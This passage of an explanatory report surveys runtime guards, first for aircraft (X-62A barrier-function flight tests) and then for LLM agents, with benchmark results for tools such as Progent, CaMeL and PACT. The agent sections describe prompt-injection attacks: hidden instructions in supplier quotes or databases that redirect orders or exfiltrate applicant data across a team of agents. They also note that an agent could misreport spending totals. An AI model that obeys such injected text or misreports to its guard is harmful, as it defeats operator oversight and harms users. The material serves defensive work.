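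The most urgent danger is not always the most harmful. If a drone is two seconds from crossing its geofence into an empty meadow, but turning away would take it into a power line, it should enter the meadow.

A guard can apply the same reasoning to a drone with a failing battery by estimating the risk of each fallback. Flying home over houses might carry a 2 per cent chance of the drone falling among people. Landing immediately in a rough field might carry a 50 per cent chance of wrecking the drone but almost no chance of hurting anyone. The operator has to decide in advance how to weigh damage to the drone against danger to people, because there is no time to consult the operator once the battery is failing.

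### Monitors for the guard's own condition

A multi-monitor guard also checks for reasons not to act. A failure monitor looks for sensor signals that are missing, outdated or outside a reasonable range. An interlock monitor identifies situations where the fallback itself would be dangerous, such as when two vehicles are connected and the fallback is a sharp manoeuvre. Auto GCAS does both, checking its subsystems and staying inactive during refuelling. A human supervisor can also change the guard's sensitivity, turn it off or trigger the fallback manually.

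When these checks keep Auto GCAS inactive because a sensor has failed, the pilot is still responsible for avoiding the ground. If a guard on an uncrewed aircraft stayed inactive for the same reason, the unproven agent would continue without protection. The guard therefore needs another fallback that does not depend on the failed part, such as climbing straight ahead to a safe altitude.

The American company Shield AI is building a multi-monitor guard that sits between Hivemind, its software for flying uncrewed aircraft, and the flight controls. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), a company blog post, describes the guard as compliant with ASTM's F3269 standard. Shield AI's partner in the project is led by Mark Skoog, who spent decades at NASA developing collision avoidance systems and multi-monitor designs.

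Logan reports three flight tests in 2025:

| Month | Aircraft | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 | The guard gave "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
| August | Believer, a remote-controlled aircraft | Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the guard intervened |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | The guard handled four kinds of encounter with other aircraft, and one case with traffic on the right and terrain as well |

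In the combined case, the aircraft turned left and climbed to avoid both dangers. The August flight is the most relevant to autonomous agents, because the guard had to overrule the agent that created the danger. In the June flight, the guard only issued alerts, so the flight demonstrated detection but not control.

All of this comes from the company selling the product. Logan does not report how many runs the team flew, how much room remained when the guard acted, or whether it ever acted unnecessarily. Shield AI planned to offer the guard to customers by mid-2026 and to add protection against aircraft that do not broadcast their position or that manoeuvre unexpectedly.

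### What a switch costs

If the model is accurate and the fallback works from the starting state, the switching algorithm keeps the vehicle within its limits whatever the agent commands. Few other methods guarantee as much with so little computation. But the guard has only two possible outputs, so a tiny change in position can produce a completely different command. The jet in the earlier example flies straight until it is 2,760 metres from the fence and then banks to 60 degrees.

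Designers can soften the switch by blending the agent's command with the fallback's as the vehicle approaches a limit. This can remove the guarantee, because the blend may be worse than either command. If the agent would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average leads straight into it. The guard would have to simulate the blended command as well before sending it.

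The fallback also replaces everything the agent was doing, including actions that were within limits. An agent near a fence may need only a small change of heading, but a prepared turn can alter its speed and altitude too. A poorly chosen fallback, like the turn at 30 degrees of bank, makes the guard intervene early.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add that a guard increases cost and complexity, introduces more parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target. They recommend using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

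Switching therefore works best for rare, brief emergencies such as an imminent ground collision, when a pilot loses little by giving up control for a few seconds. It works much less well for an agent that has to operate close to a limit, such as a drone photographing the edge of a field, because the fallback could take over on every pass.

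## Modifying the agent's commands near a limit

A safety filter passes an agent's command on unchanged when the agent is well inside its limits, and near a limit it changes the command only as much as the limit requires. For example, it can correct the course of a drone photographing the edge of a field when the drone gets near the fence, without taking over the flight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues list earlier uses in walking exoskeletons, lane keeping, robot arms and swarms of small robots. In September 2024, a filter flew on the X-62A while pilots tried to break its limits.

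### How fast the margin may shrink

The filter uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. A vehicle can leave the set only through the edge, so $h$ must not be falling when it reaches zero:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } h = 0.$$

A guard that enforced only this would ignore the agent until the last instant and then override it, much as a switch does. A guard that enforced $dh/dt \ge 0$ everywhere would never let a drone fly towards the fence at all. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which relaxes the condition away from the edge:

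$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Under the barrier condition, $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha(h)$. The designer chooses $\alpha$, which must be zero at $h = 0$ and grow as $h$ grows, so the closer the vehicle is to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall.

The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number. The fastest decline in $h$ that the condition then permits is $dh/dt = -\gamma h$, which gives $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the margin can halve every 0.7 seconds but cannot reach zero. A vehicle that starts inside the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays inside.

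The car approaching a wall shows what this means for a driver. Its margin is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, the distance left over after full braking. If $u$ is the car's acceleration towards the wall, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right), \qquad \text{so the condition becomes} \qquad u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 100 miles per hour, with braking of 8 metres per second squared and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter allows the following:

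| Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 90 m | 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 22 m | −4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

If a driver tries to hold this speed, the filter does nothing until about 45 metres of margin remain, then brakes, gently at first. A switching guard would wait until the margin had almost gone and then brake fully. The filter is smoother but has to start earlier. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 would delay the first braking until 9 metres remain, but the braking would build up five times as steeply.

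### When no command satisfies the condition

The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, the vehicle can carry out at least one command that meets the barrier condition. The car's function qualifies because full braking always meets the condition.

The distance to the wall alone does not qualify. With $h = d$, the margin shrinks at the car's speed, and no pedal can change that speed instantly. At 20 metres and 100 miles per hour, the condition with $\gamma = 1$ allows an approach of 20 metres per second, but the car is travelling at almost 45, so the filter would have no permitted command. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that an arbitrary safety function may fail in this way, especially when the vehicle's commands are bounded.

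Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give two requirements for the filter's guarantee to hold. Meeting the barrier conditions must keep the vehicle within a set of states that break no limit, and it must be possible to meet all the conditions at once from every state in that set. If a designer specifies the operator's limits but skips the second requirement, the filter fails at high speed.

### Finding the nearest permitted command

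Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter should pick the one closest to the agent's. For most vehicles, engineers can write the dynamics as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the state changes by itself and $g$ how the command affects it. The filter then solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h),$$

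where $U$ contains the commands the vehicle can carry out. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared quantity to minimise and constraints that are linear in the unknowns. Computers solve small ones quickly and reliably. Each further limit adds one more constraint.

Suppose the farmer's drone follows velocity commands and is 4 metres from the eastern fence. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, it may approach the fence at no more than 2 metres per second. The agent commands 10 metres per second east and 3 north. The nearest permitted command is 2 east and 3 north, so the drone slows its approach and keeps its full speed along the fence.

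On a chart of all possible velocities, the condition is a straight line with the permitted commands on one side. If the agent's command lies on the wrong side, the filter moves it straight across to the line. With a single limit and no bounds on the command, a formula gives the result without any search:

$$u_{\text{act}} = u_{\text{des}} + \frac{\max(0, s)}{\|\nabla h \cdot g\|^2}\,(\nabla h \cdot g)^{\top},$$

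where $s$ is the amount by which the agent's command fails the condition. Here $s$ is 8, and the filter adds 8 metres per second to the west.

### The cost of gradients

For a jet near a fence, the guard can use $h_I$, the smallest margin along the simulated fallback, as its barrier function. This works well because the fallback always meets the barrier condition, so the filter always has at least one permitted command.

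The gradient, $\nabla h_I$, is difficult to compute because the filter must calculate how the whole simulated path would shift if the jet's present bank angle, heading or altitude were slightly different. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) count the equations the filter has to solve forward in time at every update. A vehicle with $n$ state variables needs $n$ equations for the path and another $n^2$ for its sensitivity. The eight-variable model of the X-62A therefore needs 72 equations, compared with 8 for the path alone.

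The filter must also impose the barrier condition at many points along the path. A 40-second simulation in steps of a tenth of a second gives about 400 constraints on a command of just two numbers. Van Wijk and colleagues add that certification rules may exclude software that solves such a large optimisation problem in flight.

Taking a minimum causes a further problem, because the gradient jumps wherever one limit replaces another as the smallest. Alan and De Schutter (2025), in *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, replace the minimum with a smooth function that is never larger:

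$$h_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i}.$$

If two limits both have a margin of 1 and $\kappa$ is 10, the smooth version gives 0.93. A larger $\kappa$ brings it closer to the true minimum of 1. For bounded safe sets, Alan and De Schutter calculate how large $\kappa$ must be for the filter always to have a solution, provided the original limits satisfy a slightly stricter safety condition. The designer can check this before operation.

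### Blending the agent's command with the fallback's

Singletary and colleagues avoid gradients and optimisation altogether. Their guard, which they call Guardrails, sends a weighted average of the two commands:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

Here $u_b$ is the fallback's command and $\beta$ is a positive number that the designer tunes. When the jet is far from every limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the agent flies the jet, but at the edge of the safe set $\lambda$ is 1 and the fallback flies it.

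Suppose $\beta$ is 2, the agent commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards a fence, and the fallback commands 20 degrees per second away from it, written as −20:

| Margin $h_I$ | Weight $\lambda$ | Roll command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 58.5°/s |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49°/s |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 11.5°/s |
| 0.14 | 0.75 | 0°/s |
| 0 | 1 | −20°/s |

The calculation uses the value of $h_I$ but not its slope, so it needs only one simulation of the fallback, with eight equations. Mixing two permitted commands in these proportions also always gives a command the jet can carry out, as long as the permitted range has no gaps.

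An ordinary average of two safe manoeuvres can be unsafe, as when the agent would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right. This blend avoids the problem because its weights depend on the margin. If the average steers towards the obstacle, $h_I$ shrinks, and the fallback has full control by the time $h_I$ reaches zero, when it can still avoid the obstacle. Singletary and colleagues prove that the jet never leaves the safe set in their model. The proof assumes continuous time, but a real computer updates the blend in steps, so the designer needs a small extra margin for the movement between updates.

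The blend's weight depends only on the vehicle's position, not on the agent's command, so the blend can change commands that are already safe. Suppose the agent is flying parallel to the fence at a margin of 0.14 and commands no roll. The quadratic program would leave this command alone, but the blend sends −15 degrees per second and turns the aircraft away. A blend can push a drone away from the edge of a field it is photographing, unless the designer picks a $\beta$ large enough to confine the effect to a narrow strip.

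Before the jet, the team tried blending on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. The fallback was to stop and back away from the boundary. In outdoor tests, the guard stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it could cross a vertical geofence.

### The jet's model and its fallback

For the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues simulated the fallback with a model of eight equations:

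$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\phi &= P + \tfrac{N_z g}{V}\sin\phi\tan\theta, & \dot\theta &= \tfrac{g}{V}\,(N_z\cos\phi - \cos\theta),\\
\dot\psi &= \tfrac{N_z g\sin\phi}{V\cos\theta}, & \dot H &= V\sin\theta,\\
\dot p_N &= V\cos\theta\cos\psi, & \dot p_E &= V\cos\theta\sin\psi,\\
\dot P &= (u_P - P)/\tau_P, & \dot N_z &= (u_z - N_z)/\tau_z.
\end{aligned}$$

The angles $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the jet's bank, pitch and heading. $H$ is altitude, $p_N$ and $p_E$ are the positions north and east, $P$ is the roll rate, and $N_z$ is the load factor. The guard commands a roll rate $u_P$ and a load factor $u_z$, and the jet approaches each with a short lag, $\tau_P$ or $\tau_z$. The model leaves out wind and assumes that the jet always flies exactly where its nose points. It has no equation for the airspeed $V$, because the guard did not control airspeed.

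The fallback is the level 180-degree turn from the earlier fence example, in whichever direction is shorter. The jet turns at $(g/V)\tan\phi$, which is about 4.9 degrees per second at 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank.

Singletary and colleagues do not publish the exact controller but give one that would behave similarly. It rolls towards the chosen bank angle, reduces the bank as the turn nears its end, and corrects the load factor whenever the jet drifts from its altitude. The team tuned the fallback in simulation and asked pilots how it felt.

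The guard uses a level turn for both the fence and the altitude limits, because the turn takes the aircraft away from the fence without bringing it closer to the floor or ceiling. It enforces the load factor limit by clamping the agent's command.

### The September 2024 flights

The team ran the tests with the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. They flew 14 test points in five flights, and the pilots had instructions to push against the limits. A Lockheed Martin module sent the jet's state to the guard and translated the guard's commands for the flight controls.

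| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stopped at 4 g, and the measured value went slightly over |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to dive through the floor | The jet stayed between them |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll into it | The jet turned and flew along the fence |
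| Geofence and floor | Approached the fence with the nose about 5° down | The jet banked to about 60° and stayed above the floor |
| All three together | Attacked fence and floor repeatedly, in one test over ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with small load factor overshoots |

The team wanted the guard to act without jolts, restrict only motion towards a limit, and always leave the pilot some control. In the altitude test, which the jet started just under 21,000 feet, $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot never lost control completely. When he stopped pushing against the altitude ceiling and lowered the nose, $\lambda$ fell quickly and returned control to him.

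The geofence left the pilot much less control. About 25 seconds into the test, the guard's commands began to differ strongly from his, and the jet banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. For the next 25 seconds or so he commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden airspace, but $\lambda$ was close to 1 and the guard sent only small roll commands. The jet flew steadily along the boundary because his commands and the fallback's almost cancelled out, as in the row of the table above where the command is zero.

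The hardest test combined all the limits. The pilot descended from 22,000 feet towards both the fence and the altitude floor, and the guard banked the jet to 75 degrees and held it parallel to the fence while he tried to roll towards the fence. He then turned away, regained control, rolled to a 75-degree bank in the other direction and flew at the fence again with the nose down. When the jet reached the floor during this second approach, he pulled hard to stay above it, and the guard allowed the pull-up but limited the command to 4 g.

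The limits can leave little room when they act together, as they did here. At 75 degrees of bank, a 4 g pull produces an upward force of only about 1.04 times the jet's weight, which barely stops a descent from getting worse. To climb, the jet has to roll closer to level, which widens its turn towards the fence. The guard succeeded here, but the level turn it relied on had almost no spare lift for a correction.

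### Overshoot, oscillation and early intervention

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate on the test points. They also describe what they call minor safety violations, so the figure cannot mean that every measured value always stayed within its limit.

The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in more complicated ways than the model assumes. The team could have added a margin to the clamp, or used a better model of the controls and treated the load factor as a state to predict. A margin would make the jet less agile. At 200 metres per second, a clamp at 3.7 g instead of 4 g would add about 90 metres to the radius of the tightest level turn.

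The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor while the pilot pushed against it. As he pushed down, the margin shrank and the fallback gained influence, so the jet rose. The margin then grew, and the pilot regained influence and pushed down again. The motion was mild, but an agent that kept pressing on a limit could keep it going indefinitely.

Singletary and colleagues say the oscillation could be fixed with a blending function that gives the fallback more weight near the limit, or with a more forceful fallback. Either change would reduce the pilot's influence there, and the team accepted the oscillation because they considered adequate pilot authority more important.

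The third problem was that the guard became active relatively far from the floor. With this exponential, $\beta$ affects both this problem and the oscillation. A smaller $\beta$ makes the command change more gradually and gives the fallback more weight near the limit, which should calm the oscillation, but it also makes the guard act from further away. In the roll example, the command changes by 120 degrees per second for each unit of margin around the balance point when $\beta$ is 2, and by 480 when $\beta$ is 8. To improve both, the team would need a differently shaped function or a different fallback.

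In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly. Hard turns use up energy, and neither the model nor the limits covered airspeed, so the guard did nothing to prevent the slowdown. Singletary and colleagues suggest limits on pitch and on the angle at which the air meets the wings. I think the speed loss is more serious than the bobbing, because a jet that is too slow cannot fly the turn that the guard's prediction depends on.

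van Wijk and colleagues, who include two of the team behind the flights, reproduced the oscillation in a very simple simulation. An object moves along a line, the agent pushes it towards a limit with full force, and the fallback brakes with full force. The blended guard oscillated at the limit, and the quadratic program did not. They propose to keep the weighted average but have the guard calculate the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the barrier conditions, instead of reading $\lambda$ off a hand-tuned curve.

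This problem has only one unknown, so an exact formula solves it without an optimiser. The guard still uses slopes, but fewer of them, because it needs only the change in margin under two particular commands. In the simple simulation, the new guard matched the quadratic program and did not oscillate. Because its weight depends on the agent's command, it also would not interfere with a drone flying along the fence. The team has tested it on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft but reports no real flights.

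### A pilot in the agent's place

All the commands that the guard modified in September 2024 came from a human pilot, although an AI agent can also fly the X-62A. This makes no difference to the mathematics, because the guard receives a roll rate and a load factor in either case. A pilot ordered to break the limits is in one respect a harder test than a well-trained agent, which might never go near them.

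An agent could still behave in ways the pilots did not. It can reverse its commands many times a second, which would excite fast dynamics that the simplified model leaves out. It might also try to fly steadily beside a fence without pushing at it, and the blending would then nudge it away. But an agent does not need a comfortable share of control, so a designer who guards only software could accept the stronger blending that the team rejected for the pilots' sake.

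Andrew Singletary, the first author, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for autonomous robots. The Air Force funded the research. The open discussion of the blemishes makes the account more credible, but its authors have an interest in the method's success, and 14 test points are too few to reveal a rare failure.

### Filtering compared with switching

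| | Switch | Quadratic-program filter | Blended filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command near a limit | The agent's or the fallback's | The permitted command nearest the agent's | A weighted average |
| Smoothness | Jumps, and may alternate rapidly | Smooth | Smooth, but the vehicle may oscillate |
| What the guarantee needs | An accurate model and a working fallback | The same, plus a barrier condition that always has a solution | The same as the switch, plus frequent updates |
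| Computing per update | One or more simulations | Simulation, gradients and optimisation | One simulation |

The three methods differ more in how they work than in what they guarantee. With a simulated fallback, all three keep the vehicle in states from which that fallback still works, and all three fail if the model is badly wrong. The filter lets the agent continue its task near the limit, but it doesn't make the vehicle safer than a switch would.

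They differ more clearly in computing time. Kim and colleagues simulated a car with eight state variables on a five-lane road. The car's lane was clear, a vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane beyond that one. The quadratic-program filter took 27.9 milliseconds per decision on average. A switching guard that tested the fallback one step ahead took 2.6 milliseconds, and gatekeeper, which tests switching at several later moments, took 3.6. The guards had to decide every 50 milliseconds, so the filter was fast enough but used more than half the available time.

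The filter also left the car's commands unchanged less often (61 per cent of the time) than the simple switch (68 per cent) or gatekeeper (100 per cent). This measure penalises filters, since it counts a slight steering correction the same as a complete takeover. But smooth corrections do not help if the guard misjudges where the danger is. The filter caused a needless lane change because its margin came from the fallback, whose path was worse than driving on.

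Certifiers also have less experience with filters. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that ASTM's standard for run time assurance began with switching designs and that its second edition allowed for filters. A filter is worth the extra complexity when the agent has to keep working close to a limit, as the X-62A did along its fence.

### Work since the flights

In 2022, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned to make the first flight test of a filter on a full-scale aircraft, using a quadratic program to filter the commands of a neural network flying in formation. Singletary and colleagues believe that theirs was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, but they flew a blending filter with a human pilot. There appears to be no published flight test of a neural network with an optimising filter.

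The safety rules tested in HAVE HOLIDAYS may include a filter, but Aerospace Testing International's report of 5 August 2026 does not name the method. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as a next step. Doing so would require an evasive manoeuvre as the new fallback and a margin that depends on where the other aircraft goes.

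## Checking the actions of software agents

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to run the model's tool calls and return the results. The guard is part of that program and checks a proposed call before it runs, which is where Koch places most runtime checks. A tool call has a fixed form, with the tool's name and arguments such as a supplier and an amount, so the guard can check it without interpreting the model's reasoning.

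### A purchasing agent's orders

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies from a list of approved suppliers. As in Koch's example, a person must approve any order above 5,000 euros. The company also caps spending at 20,000 euros a month, and by mid-month the agent has spent 12,000.

An employee asks for printer toner. The agent compares quotes and proposes an order for 1,800 euros from Northgate, an approved supplier. The guard finds Northgate on the list, adds 1,800 to the month's total and compares the order with the approval threshold. The order passes all three checks, so the program sends it. Three more orders follow:

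| Proposed order | Month's total if sent | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|
| €1,800 from Northgate | €13,800 | Allow |
| €950 from Brightline, which is not on the list | €14,750 | Refuse |
| €5,600 from Northgate | €19,400 | Ask a manager, who approves |
| €900 from Northgate | €20,300 | Refuse |

When the guard refuses an order, it gives the agent the reason. The agent can then choose an approved supplier or tell the employee that the budget has run out. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, has the same three outcomes: allow, ask and deny. It applies its strictest safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a user's broad permission cannot override those checks.

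The guard must take the supplier list and the total from the company's records, because the agent could misreport either. It must also count orders awaiting approval. Otherwise, two orders could each fit under the cap but together exceed it.

The program must also send exactly the order that the manager approved. If the agent could change 5,600 euros to 56,000 while the manager was reading the request, the program could send an order the manager had not approved. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that prevents this by copying a call's arguments before checking them. Every later step uses the copy, which the agent cannot change.

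### Fixed permissions and sandboxes

The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold tools and passwords it does not need. A purchasing agent without access to the payroll system cannot change salaries, whatever it reads or decides. A sandbox applies the same idea to programs the agent writes and runs, using the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses they can reach.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent. Network access is off by default, the agent can typically touch only the current project's files, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the network rules for the company's own use of Codex allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

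A sandbox can contain a command without interpreting it, which is useful because there are countless ways to write a command that deletes a file. But fixed permissions do not adapt to the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. An agent needs it to refund a customer, but if the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox, any payment would be unauthorized.

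Such a theft can start with a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Tiffany and colleagues measured how well a list of permitted tools protects against such attacks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications. A language model wrote a list of permitted tools for each task. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and counted an attack as blocked only if the permitted tools offered no way to carry it out.

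On AgentDojo, the lists blocked 83 to 87 per cent of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and the agents completed at most two fewer tasks. On Toolathlon, they blocked only 32 per cent of 212 attacks, because these attacks misused tools that the task required. For example, a list that allows the purchasing agent to place orders does not restrict what it buys or from whom.

### Rules about tools and arguments

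Rules can limit how the agent uses a permitted tool. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. The company's approval rule would look like this:

```
rule @inspect_large_order
trigger CreatePurchaseOrder
check amount_above_5000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The response can also be to stop the agent, run a different action or make the model reconsider.

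An early test of AgentSpec gave a coding agent 25 categories of risky instruction, with 30 examples of each. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the risk. In the others, the agent proposed 364 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 (91 per cent). The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In a second test, on a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

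Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results therefore show that the language can express useful limits, but they provide little evidence about dangers that nobody anticipated. Rules that a language model wrote from a small set of examples caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the remaining cases.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow something the old ones did not, in which case they need approval. For the toner order, a revision that limited the agent to one supplier would take effect at once, but one that added bank transfers would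 need approval.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little loss of task success. In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval.

Progent did much worse in a 2026 comparison on harder tasks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tested it against their own guard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro:

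| Guard | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent lowered task success by about 6 percentage points on AgentDojo and 55 on AgentDyn. ActGov lowered it by 12 and 17 points, but its rules took more preparation. GPT-5.5 drafted ActGov's rules using half of each benchmark's attack cases, a solver searched the rules for gaps, and people reviewed them. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the two sets of rules between benchmarks, the agent completed only 10 per cent of AgentDyn tasks and 22 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. A company that installed such a guard would probably need to prepare new rules for its own tools.

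The guard in *Sapien* also writes rules for each task, but its rules can refer to earlier calls and their results. For the toner order, a rule could require the agent to fetch quotes and then place a single order with the cheapest approved supplier at the quoted price. An order from an approved supplier at twice the price would break this rule.

Tiffany and colleagues tested it with four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It blocked 93 to 95 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks. It also blocked 65 per cent of the Toolathlon attacks, twice as many as a list of tools did. The tests made the same strict assumption that the attacker already controls the agent, so these figures can't be compared directly with Progent's, which also reflect the model's own resistance to injected text.

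With the guard, the agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the guard and 45 without it. Across the 388 AgentDojo runs, the guard refused 54 calls, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed. Some rules were too literal. One required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

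More than 80 per cent of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, such as changing a rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. No fixed rule can reliably determine whether a summary is faithful.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a call's arguments and a database's state can raise task success rather than reduce it, because they stop wrong entries that would make the task impossible to finish. A check that the toner order isn't a duplicate could help the purchasing agent in this way.

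### Tracking where data came from

Suppose Northgate's quote contains a hidden instruction to send the order to supplier 4471. If supplier 4471 is on the approved list and the price is under the cap, the order passes every check in the table above. The guard can detect the problem only if it has a record that the supplier number came from the quote.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, tracks where an agent's data comes from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads outside text, such as a price quote, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as the price. The program that runs the plan labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against the operator's policy before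 each tool call.

The hidden sentence therefore cannot add a step to the plan. At most it can change a value, and the label on that value marks it as coming from the quote. A policy that accepts supplier numbers only from the company's list would block the order. But a supplier can still win by quoting a false low price, because the plan is supposed to compare the quoted prices.

The policy has to distinguish between the arguments of a single call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page should be allowed to determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A guard that judged the call as a whole would have to either block a legitimate email or let the page change the recipient.

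The PACT guard gives each argument a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for a message, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. A value made from several sources has the trust level of the least trusted one. In small diagnostic tests where the researchers supplied the correct origin of every value, PACT completed every task and stopped every attack.

In full AgentDojo runs, PACT had to infer the roles and origins itself. With the three strongest of the five models tested, it stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 38 to 46 per cent of the tasks, which was 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL. In a separate check on 20 real tools, PACT identified the role correctly 87 per cent of the time and the origin 77 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining errors in the full runs came from inferring roles and origins.

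*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that agents complete more tasks under a policy that checks the origin of each argument in a tool call than under an older kind that rejects consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 62.5 per cent of tasks under the argument-checking policy and 33.2 per cent under the older one. It completed 83.7 per cent with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

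#### How much CaMeL costs with newer models

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL in October 2026 on teams of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and added a coordinator that delegates work to them. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Model | No guard | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across the team |
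|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

The stronger models lost much less, probably because they write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most failures to tasks where the agent can't tell that it needs another step until it sees a tool's result. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL follows the plan it wrote at the start.

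This also helps explain why published figures for CaMeL vary so much. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-pro with CaMeL completed 20 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and no AgentDyn tasks. They had adapted CaMeL to their own test system, and AgentDyn often requires the agent to take a target from an outside document. How much CaMeL reduces task completion therefore depends heavily on the model, the implementation and how far an agent can plan a task in advance.

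Using CaMeL in each agent cut the average share of attacks that succeeded across five models from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Almost all of that reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a guard, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted but copied its text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request as if it came from a user, and it sent the email.

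Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached to the data. After this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded. They tested only teams in which each agent takes requests from a single coordinator, so their result doesn't cover agents that message each other freely.

#### Combining origin tracking with limited permissions

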